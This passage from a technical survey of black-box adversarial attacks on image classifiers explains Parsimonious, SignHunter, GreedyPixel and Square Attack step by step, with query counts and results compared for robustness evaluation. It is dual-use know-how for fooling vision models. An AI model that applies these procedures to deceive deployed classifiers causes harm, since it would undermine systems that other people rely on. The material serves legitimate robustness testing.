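Parsimonious avoids most of these queries with lazy evaluation, a technique that Minoux published in 1978. Under submodularity, gains can only shrink, so an old measurement is an upper bound on the current gain. If a block's fresh gain beats the old gains of all the others, it must be the best choice, and there is no need to measure the others again. The attack stores the old gains in a heap, a data structure that keeps the largest entry on top. Insertion runs as follows:

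1. For each block outside $S$, query the model with that block switched to plus epsilon, and put its gain in the heap.
2. Take the top block off the heap and measure its gain again if $S$ has changed since the last measurement.
3. If the fresh gain is positive and larger than the next entry, add the block to $S$. If it is larger than the next entry but not positive, stop. Otherwise, return the block to the heap with its fresh gain.
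4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search stops or the heap is empty.

Suppose four blocks have starting gains of 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05. The search inserts the first block. It then remeasures the second and gets 0.08, which is below the third block's old gain of 0.10, so the second goes back into the heap. The search remeasures the third block, gets 0.09, and inserts it because 0.09 is above 0.08. It remeasures the second block and gets 0.03, which is positive and the largest gain left, so it inserts that block too. The last block's gain is remeasured as −0.06, and the search stops. Lazy evaluation takes eight queries to measure the gains, while a plain greedy search takes ten. With 192 blocks the saving can be much larger, although the worst case is no better than for plain greedy search.

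Deletion then applies the same procedure to the blocks in $S$, measuring the gain from switching each one back to minus epsilon. Unlike SimBA, the attack can therefore undo an insertion that later insertions have made harmful. At the end of the pass, it compares $S$ with its complement and keeps whichever has the higher loss.

Because $F$ isn't submodular, the entries in the heap aren't true upper bounds. A block's gain may rise after other insertions, as in the two-pixel example, while its old low value keeps it near the bottom of the heap. The search may then stop without measuring the block's gain again. The attack reconsiders the block in the next round, after splitting it into smaller ones.

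### From coarse blocks to fine ones

Measuring every component separately would need as many queries as finite differences. Parsimonious therefore starts with large square blocks, each in a single colour channel, and gives all the components in a block the same sign. For ImageNet, Moon and colleagues define the perturbation on a 256 by 256 grid and stretch it to the 299 by 299 image by copying the nearest value. The starting blocks are 32 by 32 pixels, so each channel has 8 rows and 8 columns of blocks, and the three channels have 192 blocks. On the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, the starting blocks are 4 by 4 pixels, which also gives 192.

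$S$ starts empty, so the search begins at the corner where every pixel is darkened by epsilon. After a round of insertion and deletion, the attack splits every block into four. The four new blocks keep the sign of the block they came from, and the next round starts from there.

Even a round over 192 blocks would use 192 queries to measure gains before changing the image. The attack therefore processes the blocks in batches of 64, completing insertion and deletion in one batch before measuring the next. It begins to improve the image after 64 queries, but it can choose the best block only from within a batch.

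Every block needs at least one query per round, as a candidate for either insertion or deletion. We can use this minimum to calculate how far the search can get on ImageNet.

| Block side | Number of blocks | Minimum queries to finish this round |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 192 | 192 |
| 16 | 768 | 960 |
| 8 | 3,072 | 4,032 |
| 4 | 12,288 | 16,320 |
| 2 | 49,152 | 65,472 |
| 1 | 196,608 | 262,080 |

The attack can never finish the round with 4-pixel blocks within 10,000 queries, or the round with single pixels within 100,000. Most attacks succeed much earlier, and the median successful untargeted attack on ImageNet took only 237 queries. If half of the 192 starting blocks end up in $S$, the first round alone takes at least 380, because the search must measure the inserted blocks again. A typical image therefore probably needs nothing finer than 32-pixel blocks.

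### Results against NES and Bandits

Moon and colleagues ran three experiments, all on images that were correctly classified before the attack. In the first, they attacked an adversarially trained wide ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a radius of 8/255 and up to 20,000 queries. In the other two, they attacked a normally trained Inception v3 on ImageNet, with a radius of 0.05. The untargeted experiment used 10,000 images and up to 10,000 queries, and the targeted experiment used 1,000 images and up to 100,000 queries. Each image in the targeted experiment had one randomly chosen target class, the same for every attack.

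| Experiment | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries | Average on images that NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 |
| | Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 520 |
| | Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | 1,660 |
| | Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
| | Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |
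| ImageNet, targeted | NES | 99.7% | 16,284 | 12,650 | 16,284 |
| | Bandits | 92.3% | 26,421 | 18,642 | 26,421 |
| | Parsimonious | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 | 7,371 |

Parsimonious succeeded most often and needed the fewest queries in all three tests. The comparison was also fair, because Moon and colleagues tuned the competing attacks. On CIFAR-10, they tried 135 combinations of settings for each of NES and Bandits. For the targeted test, they tried 20 for Bandits, because the original Bandits paper had no targeted results to take settings from.

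On CIFAR-10, Parsimonious succeeded against a robust model on eight more of the 1,000 images than white-box PGD, which succeeded on 47.2%. PGD ran for only 20 steps, and more steps or several random starts might have closed the gap. Without using gradients, Parsimonious still roughly matched a standard gradient attack, averaging 1,261 queries per success.

Moon, An and Song (2019) set epsilon to 8 in the CIFAR-10 command and to 0.05 in the ImageNet commands in their code repository, *parsimonious blackbox attack*, so the two scripts use different pixel scales.

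### Smaller radii

The untargeted ImageNet test also covered radii of 0.03 and 0.01. Moon and colleagues retuned NES and Bandits for each radius, trying 81 hyperparameter combinations for Bandits. The last column gives the reduction in average queries relative to Bandits, on the images that NES attacked successfully.

| Radius | PGD | Bandits | Parsimonious | Lead over Bandits | Reduction in queries |
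|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 3.6 points | 38% |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 91.3% | 95.9% | 4.6 points | 31% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 8.9 points | 19% |

As the radius shrinks, Parsimonious's lead in success rate more than doubles, while its saving in queries halves. The two attacks therefore perform more alike on easy images at small radii, and Parsimonious's advantage comes increasingly from the hard ones.

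The PGD column matters more for measuring robustness. At a radius of 0.01, PGD failed to find adversarial examples for only 0.5% of the images, while Parsimonious failed for 18.7%. An evaluator who ran only Parsimonious with 10,000 queries would greatly overestimate this model's robustness.

### Sensitivity to the block size

Gradient estimation needs a learning rate, a probe distance and other settings, which an attacker with limited queries can't easily tune on the target. Moon and colleagues argue that Parsimonious is easier to use because the starting block size is its only hyperparameter. The method has two other settings, a batch size of 64 and a single pass per round, but they kept these the same throughout.

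To test the claim, they ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet, giving Parsimonious starting blocks of 32, 64 and 128 pixels and varying the exploration setting, probe distance and tile size for Bandits. The success rate of Parsimonious stayed high and hardly changed, while the success rate and average number of queries of Bandits varied more. This held at every query limit they plotted.

Larger starting blocks do so little harm because they add few queries. A grid of 128-pixel blocks has 12 blocks and the next grid has 48, so starting at 128 pixels adds as few as 60 queries before the search reaches the usual 32-pixel blocks. Smaller starting blocks would be a harder test, since a start at 8 pixels means 3,072 blocks in the first round, but the experiment didn't include them. The comparison also favours Parsimonious because it varied one Parsimonious setting over a factor of four, but two of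 the three Bandits settings over a factor of 100. The results are good evidence that users of Parsimonious don't need to tune the block size, and weaker evidence that Bandits is unusually sensitive to its settings.

### Tests by other researchers

Meunier and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiments with a different copy of Inception v3 and got nearly the same results. The untargeted attack succeeded on 98.4% of images, averaging 702 queries, and the targeted attack on 100%, averaging 7,184. Their best evolution strategy did slightly better in the untargeted test, with 99.2% and 630 queries, but Parsimonious did slightly better than all their attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

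A similar split between normal and robust models appears in the much larger comparison in *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura et al., 2025), which tested 19 ImageNet models on 5,000 images with a radius of 4/255. On the one normally trained model, a ResNet-50, Parsimonious reached a success rate of 72.04% after 1,000 iterations, compared with 84.64% for Square Attack, which places its squares freely instead of on a grid. On the 18 robust models, Parsimonious beat Square Attack on 16, tied on one and lost on one, always by less than one percentage point. These success rates include images already misclassified before the attack, so they are higher than rates computed in the usual way. Counting only correctly classified images would widen the gaps between attacks somewhat but leave their order on each model the same.

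An evaluator therefore shouldn't choose between the two attacks based only on results from normally trained models. On Inception v3, Parsimonious averages 722 queries and Square Attack 197, but this familiar comparison is weak evidence of which attack will find more adversarial examples on a robust model.

Oe and colleagues also kept the restriction to corners but dropped the square blocks and the ranking by gain. Their attack divides the image into superpixels (compact patches of similar colour) and flips the sign of one patch at a time in random order, keeping any flip that doesn't lower the loss. After 1,000 iterations it beat Parsimonious on all 19 models, for instance by 50.16% to 46.96% on a robust ResNet-50. Since the patches and the search procedure both changed, the result doesn't show whether ranking the blocks is worth the queries it takes.

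## SignHunter: flipping signs in halves

SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, uses one query on a block and immediately keeps or undoes the change, whereas Parsimonious measures 64 blocks before it changes the image. SignHunter's first block is the whole image, and the blocks halve in size after each pass.

### Matching the gradient's signs

Let $q$ be a list of signs, one for each component of the image, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss. The directional derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as the image moves along $q$:

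$$D_q L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i g_i.$$

As with the corners that Parsimonious searches, the best list copies the gradient's signs. The attacker can't see the individual terms but can compare totals. Flipping the signs in a block $B$ changes the total by

$$-2 \sum_{i \in B} q_i g_i,$$

which is positive when the wrong signs in the block outweigh the right ones. SignHunter uses this as follows:

1. Start with a random list of signs, or all plus. Move every component by epsilon in the direction of its sign, and query the model.
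2. Flip all the signs and query again. Undo the flip unless the loss has risen.
3. Do the same for the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, each eighth and so on, down to single components.
4. Stop when the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out. If neither has happened after the single components, start again from the current image.

Take a gradient of (4, 1, −3, −2) and a start with all signs plus.

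| Query | Signs | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + | 0 | starting point |
| 2 | − − − − | 0 | no gain, undo |
| 3 | − − + + | −10 | loss falls, undo |
| 4 | + + − − | 10 | keep |

The search reaches the maximum of 10 in four queries. Flipping the signs one at a time takes five queries, with totals of 0, −8, −2, 6 and 10. In the published pseudocode, SignHunter keeps a flip that leaves the loss unchanged, and with that rule it would have needed only three queries.

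The number of queries SignHunter saves depends on how the signs are arranged. If the gradient were (1, −1, 1, −1), flipping either half or the whole would leave the total at zero, and SignHunter would take eight queries. It saves more when neighbouring components share a sign, as they often do in images.

### The query bound

In the last pass each block is a single component, so each flip reveals one sign. A complete run takes at most $2^{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1}$ queries, or $2n$ when $n$ is a power of two. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that after a complete run SignHunter is at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method, if the measured differences in loss reflect the slope well enough.

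Flipping signs one at a time has a better query bound than SignHunter, $n + 1$ instead of $2n$. SignHunter's coarse flips are useful only if the attack succeeds long before the last pass. On a 299 by 299 image it has to, because the paper gives $2n$ as 536,406 queries and the usual limit is 10,000. Even if every query returned the exact number of wrong signs, recovering all the signs would take at least $n / \log_2(n+1)$ queries, or about 14,900. Within the limit, the smallest blocks for which SignHunter completes a pass contain 66 components.

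A coarse flip can help because it works like a vote in which each gradient component is weighted by its magnitude. If the loss is linear, the correct signs carry at least half of the block's total gradient magnitude after each decision. A component larger in magnitude than all the others in its block combined must therefore have the right sign. It keeps that sign in later passes because it also outweighs the rest of every smaller block that contains it. Small components may keep the wrong sign until the blocks are small too.

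An attack can succeed even when many of those small components have the wrong sign. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the one-step test by Ilyas and colleagues on three networks. The attack fooled the networks on about 70% of images when given correct signs for only the largest 30% of the gradient's components.

### Gradient estimation or direct search

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe SignHunter as estimating only the signs of the gradient. They derive it from the directional derivative, divide each difference in loss by a probe distance, as in finite differences, and measure how closely the estimated signs match those of the true gradient.

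SignHunter estimates a directional derivative by subtracting the starting loss from a candidate's loss and dividing by a constant. Neither step changes which of two candidates has the higher loss, so the algorithm only compares losses. The probe distance is set to epsilon, so every query in the first run is a corner of the L-infinity ball and may already be an adversarial example.

Although the gradient explains why SignHunter works, the method is a direct search, and the distinction matters when the loss curves. A very short probe would measure the slope at the original image. SignHunter compares losses at the full radius, so it keeps a flip that helps there even if the local slope points the other way. On CIFAR-10 under an L2 limit, the fast gradient sign method failed on 32% of images with the true gradient, while SignHunter failed on 21%. SignHunter averaged 692 queries per success, about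 a ninth of the 6,144 that the paper gives for recovering every sign. Some of the extra successes may have come after a restart, but a method that only recovered the gradient's signs should not beat the fast gradient sign method by this much.

Restarts are also flawed, because the second run starts from the corner that the first run found but still moves each component by only epsilon. A component whose sign reverses returns to its original value instead of crossing to the opposite edge, so the candidates are no longer corners. On a robust MNIST model, the loss dropped after roughly every $2n$ queries (1,568 for a 28 by 28 image). Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suggest doubling the step after a restart but didn't test it. The problem doesn't arise on ImageNet, where the first run never finishes.

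### Results on normally trained models

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran untargeted attacks on normally trained classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (Inception v3), using 1,000 images from each dataset and up to 10,000 queries per image. They compared SignHunter with Bandits, NES and ZO-SignSGD, which estimates a gradient and steps along its signs. Each cell gives the failure rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

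| Dataset, radius | SignHunter | Bandits | NES | ZO-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 0%, 11 | 68%, 328 | 63%, 235 | 63%, 157 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 12/255 | 7%, 121 | 95%, 432 | 37%, 313 | 37%, 161 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 0.05 | 2%, 579 | 7%, 1,010 | 26%, 1,536 | 23%, 1,055 |
| MNIST, L2 3 | 4%, 1,064 | 59%, 673 | 63%, 361 | 75%, 881 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 127/255 | 21%, 692 | 39%, 1,202 | 67%, 497 | 80%, 528 |
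| ImageNet, L2 5 | 23%, 1,986 | 11%, 1,636 | 42%, 1,394 | 52%, 931 |

SignHunter is clearly ahead in all three L-infinity tests. The MNIST result shows that a successful perturbation can be coarse. By the eleventh query, SignHunter is testing eighths of the image, each 98 pixels, or three and a half rows. A typical adversarial digit therefore differs from the original by a few horizontal bands.

According to the paper's abstract, SignHunter is 3.8 times less failure-prone than the other attacks combined. The table gives the same ratio when SignHunter's average failure rate of 9.5% is compared with the 36% average for the best competitor in each row. Nearly all of that advantage comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Averaged over the two ImageNet rows, Bandits fails less often than SignHunter, at 9% against 12.5%.

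The Bandits results on the small datasets also look too poor to be a fair measure of the method. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the competitors on an artificial loss function, not on a classifier, and invited other researchers to supply better settings. Bandits then failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The test by Moon and colleagues should have been harder, because it used an adversarially trained network and a smaller radius, but Bandits failed on only 61% of images. Moon and colleagues allowed twice as many queries, but half of the successes took fewer than 460, so the higher limit can't explain the gap.

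### Results on robust models

The CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks from two public challenges are a better test for an evaluator. Both networks were adversarially trained, and SignHunter attacked 10,000 images on each with up to 5,000 queries. The table shows each network's accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
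| Best earlier black-box entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| SignHunter | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| PGD with restarts | 89.71% | 45.71% |
| Strongest white-box attack in early 2019 | 88.56% | 44.71% |

The earlier black-box entries attacked surrogate models and never queried the target, so beating them is weak evidence that SignHunter searches well. The white-box rows are more informative. SignHunter came within two percentage points of PGD on both models without using a gradient, but an evaluator who relied on it alone would have overstated robust accuracy by two to three points.

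There was no such challenge for ImageNet, so the same paper tested a network trained on adversarial examples made with other models. This defence, ensemble adversarial training, is designed to resist surrogate attacks. At a radius of 0.0625, the best surrogate attack had produced an error rate of 33.4%. SignHunter raised the error rate from 26.7% to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.8% after 1,000.

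### Why SignHunter is weak in L2

SignHunter changes every component by the same amount, so its L2 version is in effect the L-infinity attack with a much smaller radius. Under an L2 limit of $r$, each component can change by at most $r/\sqrt{n}$. On MNIST with a limit of 3, this is 3/28, or about 0.11 per pixel, compared with 0.3 in the L-infinity test. On ImageNet with a limit of 5, it is about 0.01 instead of 0.05.

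Other attacks can distribute the same L2 length unevenly across pixels. On MNIST, NES could move ten pixels by 0.95 each and leave the rest unchanged. If the loss is linear, the best L2 perturbation follows the gradient and raises the loss by $r\|g\|_2$, while the best list of signs raises it by only $r\|g\|_1/\sqrt{n}$. With $r = 1$ and the gradient (4, 1, −3, −2), these increases are 5.5 and 5. The gap widens when a few components dominate. For (9, 0.5, −0.3, −0.2), the increases are 9.0 and 5.

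### Strips, patches and later sign-flipping attacks

SignHunter splits the list of components into consecutive runs, which form horizontal strips on an image. A comparison of attacks on 19 ImageNet models by Oe and colleagues suggests that strips work well at first and badly later. After 100 iterations, SignHunter had a higher success rate than Parsimonious and Square Attack on every model. On one robust ResNet-50, its success rate rose only from 41.98% to 44.06% between 100 and 1,000 iterations, while that of Parsimonious rose from 41.24% to 46.96%. On normally trained ImageNet models, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack needs 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than SignHunter on average.

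Oe and colleagues' Superpixel Attack can be read as SignHunter with better blocks. It also begins by flipping the whole image, then divides each colour channel into up to 4 patches of similar colour, then up to 16, then up to 64. Without using a surrogate, it was six percentage points ahead of SignHunter after 1,000 iterations on the same ResNet-50. To isolate the effect of shape, Oe and colleagues ran one search procedure with many kinds of patch on a robust ResNet-18. Compact patches with little colour variation had the highest success rates. SignHunter's long strips are not compact, which probably explains part of its slow progress.

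A faster search order doesn't necessarily improve the attack. A variant called Accelerated SignHunter did worse than the original on all 19 models after 100 iterations. After 1,000 iterations, it had succeeded on 55.80% of images against the normally trained ResNet-50, compared with 80.80% for SignHunter.

*Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, introduced the Sign Flip Attack, which has a name similar to SignHunter's but works under a different threat model. It flips a few signs at random and uses only the predicted label, so its query counts are not comparable with those of score-based attacks.

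### GreedyPixel: one pixel at a time

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) changes one pixel at a time, whereas SignHunter starts with large groups of signs. For each pixel, the attack tries all eight combinations of plus and minus epsilon in the three colour channels and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin loss. It visits the pixels with the largest gradient values in a surrogate model first, but uses the target model's scores to choose every change.

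Each pixel takes eight queries, so one pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on a 224 by 224 image. With a limit of 20,000 queries, the attack reaches only 5% of the pixels in the larger image. Wang and colleagues also replaced the surrogate's order with two others, in tests on normally trained models with a radius of 4/255. The average query counts appear to count each failure as the full 20,000.

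| Source of the pixel order | CIFAR-10: success, average queries | ImageNet: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the target (white-box) | 100%, 1,510 | 86.1%, 7,826 |
| Gradient of a surrogate | 100%, 1,997 | 60.0%, 13,152 |
| Random, no surrogate | 100%, 2,220 | 54.9%, 14,149 |

The surrogate helps only modestly. It reduces the number of queries by about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and raises the success rate on ImageNet by five percentage points.

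Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but their experiments with a limited radius left out SignHunter, Parsimonious and Square Attack. Oe and colleagues used the same radius on a normally trained ResNet-50, so their results allow a rough check. SignHunter's 80.80% after 1,000 iterations includes images that the model already got wrong. Even if a quarter of the images were in that group, SignHunter would have succeeded on about 74% of the rest, against 60.0% for GreedyPixel, which used twenty times as many queries. The two studies used different test images, but the gap is wide.

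GreedyPixel does better on small images. Against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, it achieved success rates of 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3%, within half a percentage point of white-box AutoAttack on each. It had 20,000 queries per image, enough for two full passes, and didn't stop early. The second pass can lower the loss further because a later change can alter the best choice for a pixel that the attack has already visited. Wang and colleagues state that no change to a single pixel can lower the loss further after one pass, but only a full pass with no changes would establish that.

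## Running Square Attack step by step

Parsimonious and SignHunter divide the image into fixed blocks, whereas the squares in Square Attack can overlap those from earlier steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed separate versions for L-infinity and L2 limits. The versions differ in the starting image and in the changes they try.

### The L-infinity version

The tester first checks that the model classifies the original image correctly. The attack then runs as follows:

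1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, draw plus or minus epsilon at random and add it to the whole stripe. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1 and query the model.
2. Look up the current side length $h$ in the size schedule.
3. Pick a random position for an $h$ by $h$ square that lies wholly inside the image.
4. Draw one random sign for each colour channel. Add plus or minus $2\epsilon$, according to that sign, to every value of the channel inside the square.
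5. Clip each value so that it lies within epsilon of the original and between 0 and 1.
6. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the lowest so far, keep the new image. Otherwise, return to the previous one.
7. Stop when the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The step is $2\epsilon$ so that a value at one end of its allowed range can reach the other end. The table shows three values from one channel of a square, where $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the channel's sign is plus.

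| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Current image | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| After adding 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| After clipping to the ball | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| After clipping to valid values | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The first value moves from the bottom of its range to the top. The second was already at the top, and clipping returns it there. The third stops at 1, only 0.02 above its original value. All of the channel's values inside the square are now as high as the limits allow, regardless of what the earlier steps did there.

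Each step tints the square with a single colour. The attack adds this colour to the original pixel values, so the photograph remains visible underneath. The change in each of the three channels can be positive or negative, which gives eight possible colours. Three plus signs make the area lighter, while a plus for red and a minus for green and blue give it a red tint. Pixels with values near 0 or 1 get a weaker tint.

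In Square Attack, a later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the attack can correct early choices that SimBA would have to keep. If a small square lands in an area that already has a single tint, one draw in eight repeats that tint and leaves the image unchanged. A tester can avoid wasting a query on such a candidate by comparing it with the current image first.

The stripes alone sometimes cause a misclassification. On VGG-16-BN, the median successful attack took one query, so at least half of the successful attacks worked before adding any squares.

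### The size schedule

The side length depends on $p$, the fraction of the image's pixels that a square covers. For an image $w$ pixels wide and high,

$$h = \text{the nearest whole number to } \sqrt{p\,w^2}.$$

The tester chooses the starting value of $p$, and the attack halves it at fixed points. For a budget of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues halve $p$ after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. For a 224-pixel image and a starting $p$ of 0.05, the first square covers about 2,509 pixels, so $h$ is 50, the rounded square root of that area. The first halving reduces $h$ to 35, because halving the area divides the side by about 1.41.

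Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks for PyTorch, adds a halving at 500 queries to the eight in the published schedule, so its squares are one size smaller from then on.

| Queries | Side in pixels, published schedule | Side in pixels, Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 25 | 25 |
| 200 to 500 | 18 | 18 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 18 | 13 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 13 | 9 |
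| 2,000 to 4,000 | 9 | 6 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 2 |

In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, Wang (2022) also included the halving at 500 queries and called that list the original, so the published list may have left it out by accident. Most attacks on normally trained models finish before 500 queries, so the difference matters mainly on hard images.

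The halving points scale with the query budget. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) gives them as 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the budget. With 1,000 queries, they fall at 1, 5, 20, 100, 200, 400, 600 and 800. AutoAttack instead uses the halving points for 10,000 queries with a budget of 5,000.

The query budget affects the search long before it runs out. At query 500, the published schedule uses 18-pixel squares in a run of 10,000 queries but 6-pixel squares in a run of 1,000. A tester can't treat the success rate at query 1,000 of a longer run as the result of a 1,000-query attack, because the shorter run would have moved to small squares sooner. For this reason, Tariolle and Yger kept the budget the same within each comparison.

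The exact halving points matter much less. Wang tried two other lists on three ImageNet models. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged 78 queries with the original list and 92 and 74 with the other two. The list that averaged 74 did worse than the original on Inception v3, with 236 queries against 218. Wang also tried painting several squares per query. On ResNet-50, two squares raised the average to 84 and sixteen raised it to 194, with no gain in success rate. Sixteen random squares probably include some that help and some that hurt, and the attack has to accept or reject them together.

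### Which loss to use

The margin loss is the default for untargeted attacks. Tariolle and Yger compared it with the cross-entropy loss on ResNet-50, using a radius of 8/255 and a budget of 15,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. The two figures may not cover exactly the same images, since 98.7% fits 74 successes out of 75 and can't come from a set of 100. The gap of almost 14 points is still large enough to make the margin loss the better choice.

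Targeted attacks reverse the advice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the targeted form of the margin loss needed too many queries, and suggest that the highest-scoring other class keeps changing, so that successive squares undo each other's work. They minimise the cross-entropy loss of the target class $t$ instead:

$$L(\hat{x}, t) = -f_t(\hat{x}) + \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(\hat{x})}.$$

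Here the $f_k$ are logits. The loss falls when the target's score rises relative to all the other scores together, so it doesn't depend on which class is in second place. Torchattacks uses the margin loss by default in both modes, so a tester running a targeted attack has to select cross-entropy by hand.

### The L2 version

An L2 limit applies to the whole perturbation, so the L2 version of Square Attack keeps the total L2 norm at epsilon and moves perturbation from one window to another.

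To build each new piece of perturbation, the attack splits a square window into two halves, side by side or one above the other, and gives them opposite signs. In each half, the magnitude is largest at the centre and falls toward the edges. In a window 8 pixels wide, before scaling, it is 1.46 at the centre of a half, 0.46 one pixel away, 0.21 two pixels away and 0.04 at the far edge. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful L2 perturbations tend to concentrate large changes on a few pixels.

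The attack starts by covering the image with a 5 by 5 grid of these patterns, with a random sign for each colour channel of each tile. It scales the whole perturbation to length epsilon and clips the image to valid values. Each step then does the following:

1. Pick two random windows of side $h$, called $W_1$ and $W_2$. The side is at least 3 pixels.
2. In each colour channel, measure the length of the perturbation in the two windows together.
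3. Set the perturbation in $W_2$ to zero.
4. In $W_1$, scale the existing perturbation to length 1 and add a new two-centred pattern, also of length 1 and with a random sign.
5. Scale the result in $W_1$ to the length measured in step 2, plus a share of any unused length.
6. Clip, query the model, and keep the new image if the margin has fallen.

Suppose the image has one channel, the windows don't overlap, and there is no unused length. If the perturbation has length 3 in $W_1$ and 4 in $W_2$, the step changes the length in $W_1$ to $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and the length in $W_2$ to 0. The squared lengths add because the windows cover different pixels. If the rest of the perturbation has length 12, the total length is 13 before and after the step.

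Unused length appears when clipping to valid values shortens the perturbation. With $\nu$ for the current perturbation and $c$ for the number of channels, the length available to channel $i$ is

$$\epsilon_{\text{avail}}^{i} = \sqrt{\|\nu_{W_1 \cup W_2,\, i}\|_2^2 + \frac{\epsilon^2 - \|\nu\|_2^2}{c}}.$$

If epsilon is 13 in the example but clipping has cut the total to 12.5, the unused part of the squared budget is $13^2 - 12.5^2 = 12.75$. The new length in $W_1$ is then $\sqrt{25 + 12.75}$, or about 6.1, which brings the total back to 13.

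When the windows overlap, the attack has to clear $W_2$ before it writes to $W_1$. Otherwise, it would erase part of the new pattern and make the perturbation's norm too small.

### What each choice saves

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one choice at a time to measure its effect. They ran every variant of the L-infinity attack on the same normally trained ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet images, an epsilon of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. "Scattered pixels" means a step changes as many pixels as a square would, but at random places.

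| Shape of the change | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | independent | random signs | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
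| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random signs | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from gathering the changed pixels into a square, which cuts the average from 401 to 153. Using one sign per channel then cuts it to 73. With scattered pixels, the same rule lowers the average only from 401 to 339, so a uniform sign apparently helps most when the pixels are neighbours. Letting the sign differ between channels also helps. Using one sign for all three can only lighten or darken the square, and takes 129 queries on average.

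Starting with vertical stripes helps most on easy images. Compared with random signs, it more than halves the median number of queries, from 26 to 11, but reduces the average by only a fifth. Hard images take many steps, and the squares replace much of the starting pattern along the way.

Rectangles took 93 queries, but some of the extra queries may be due to the rectangles' size rather than their shape. The researchers set each rectangle's width and height by multiplying the square's side by separate random factors. The average area stayed the same, but individual areas varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 times the average.

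Every variant succeeded on all the images, so the experiment measures only speed on an easy model. It can't show which choices matter for finding adversarial examples on a robust one. All the variants used a $p$ of 0.05, the best value for the full attack, and some of the other variants might do better with a different value.

For the L2 version, with an epsilon of 5 on the same model, the starting pattern hardly matters. The full attack took 616 queries on average, compared with 655 to 696 for other starting patterns. Dropping one of the two centres raised the average only to 650. Using independent signs within the window had a larger effect, raising the average to 1,050 and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%.

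### Choosing the starting size

The starting value of $p$ is the main setting a tester must choose. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50. On a 224-pixel image, these values make the first square 25 to 142 pixels wide. The L-infinity attack succeeded on every image at every value, with an average below 140 queries and a median below 20. The L2 version performed about equally well from 0.05 to 0.4 and slightly worse below that.

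Tuning $p$ therefore helps little against a normally trained ImageNet model. The evidence is weaker for other tasks, because the experiment covered only one model that was easy to attack, and the same researchers used quite different values of $p$ elsewhere.

| Task | Starting $p$ |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted, L-infinity | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, L2 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, targeted, L-infinity | 0.01 |
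| ImageNet, targeted, L2 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 and most MNIST models, L-infinity | 0.3 |
| Two adversarially trained MNIST models, L-infinity | 0.8 |

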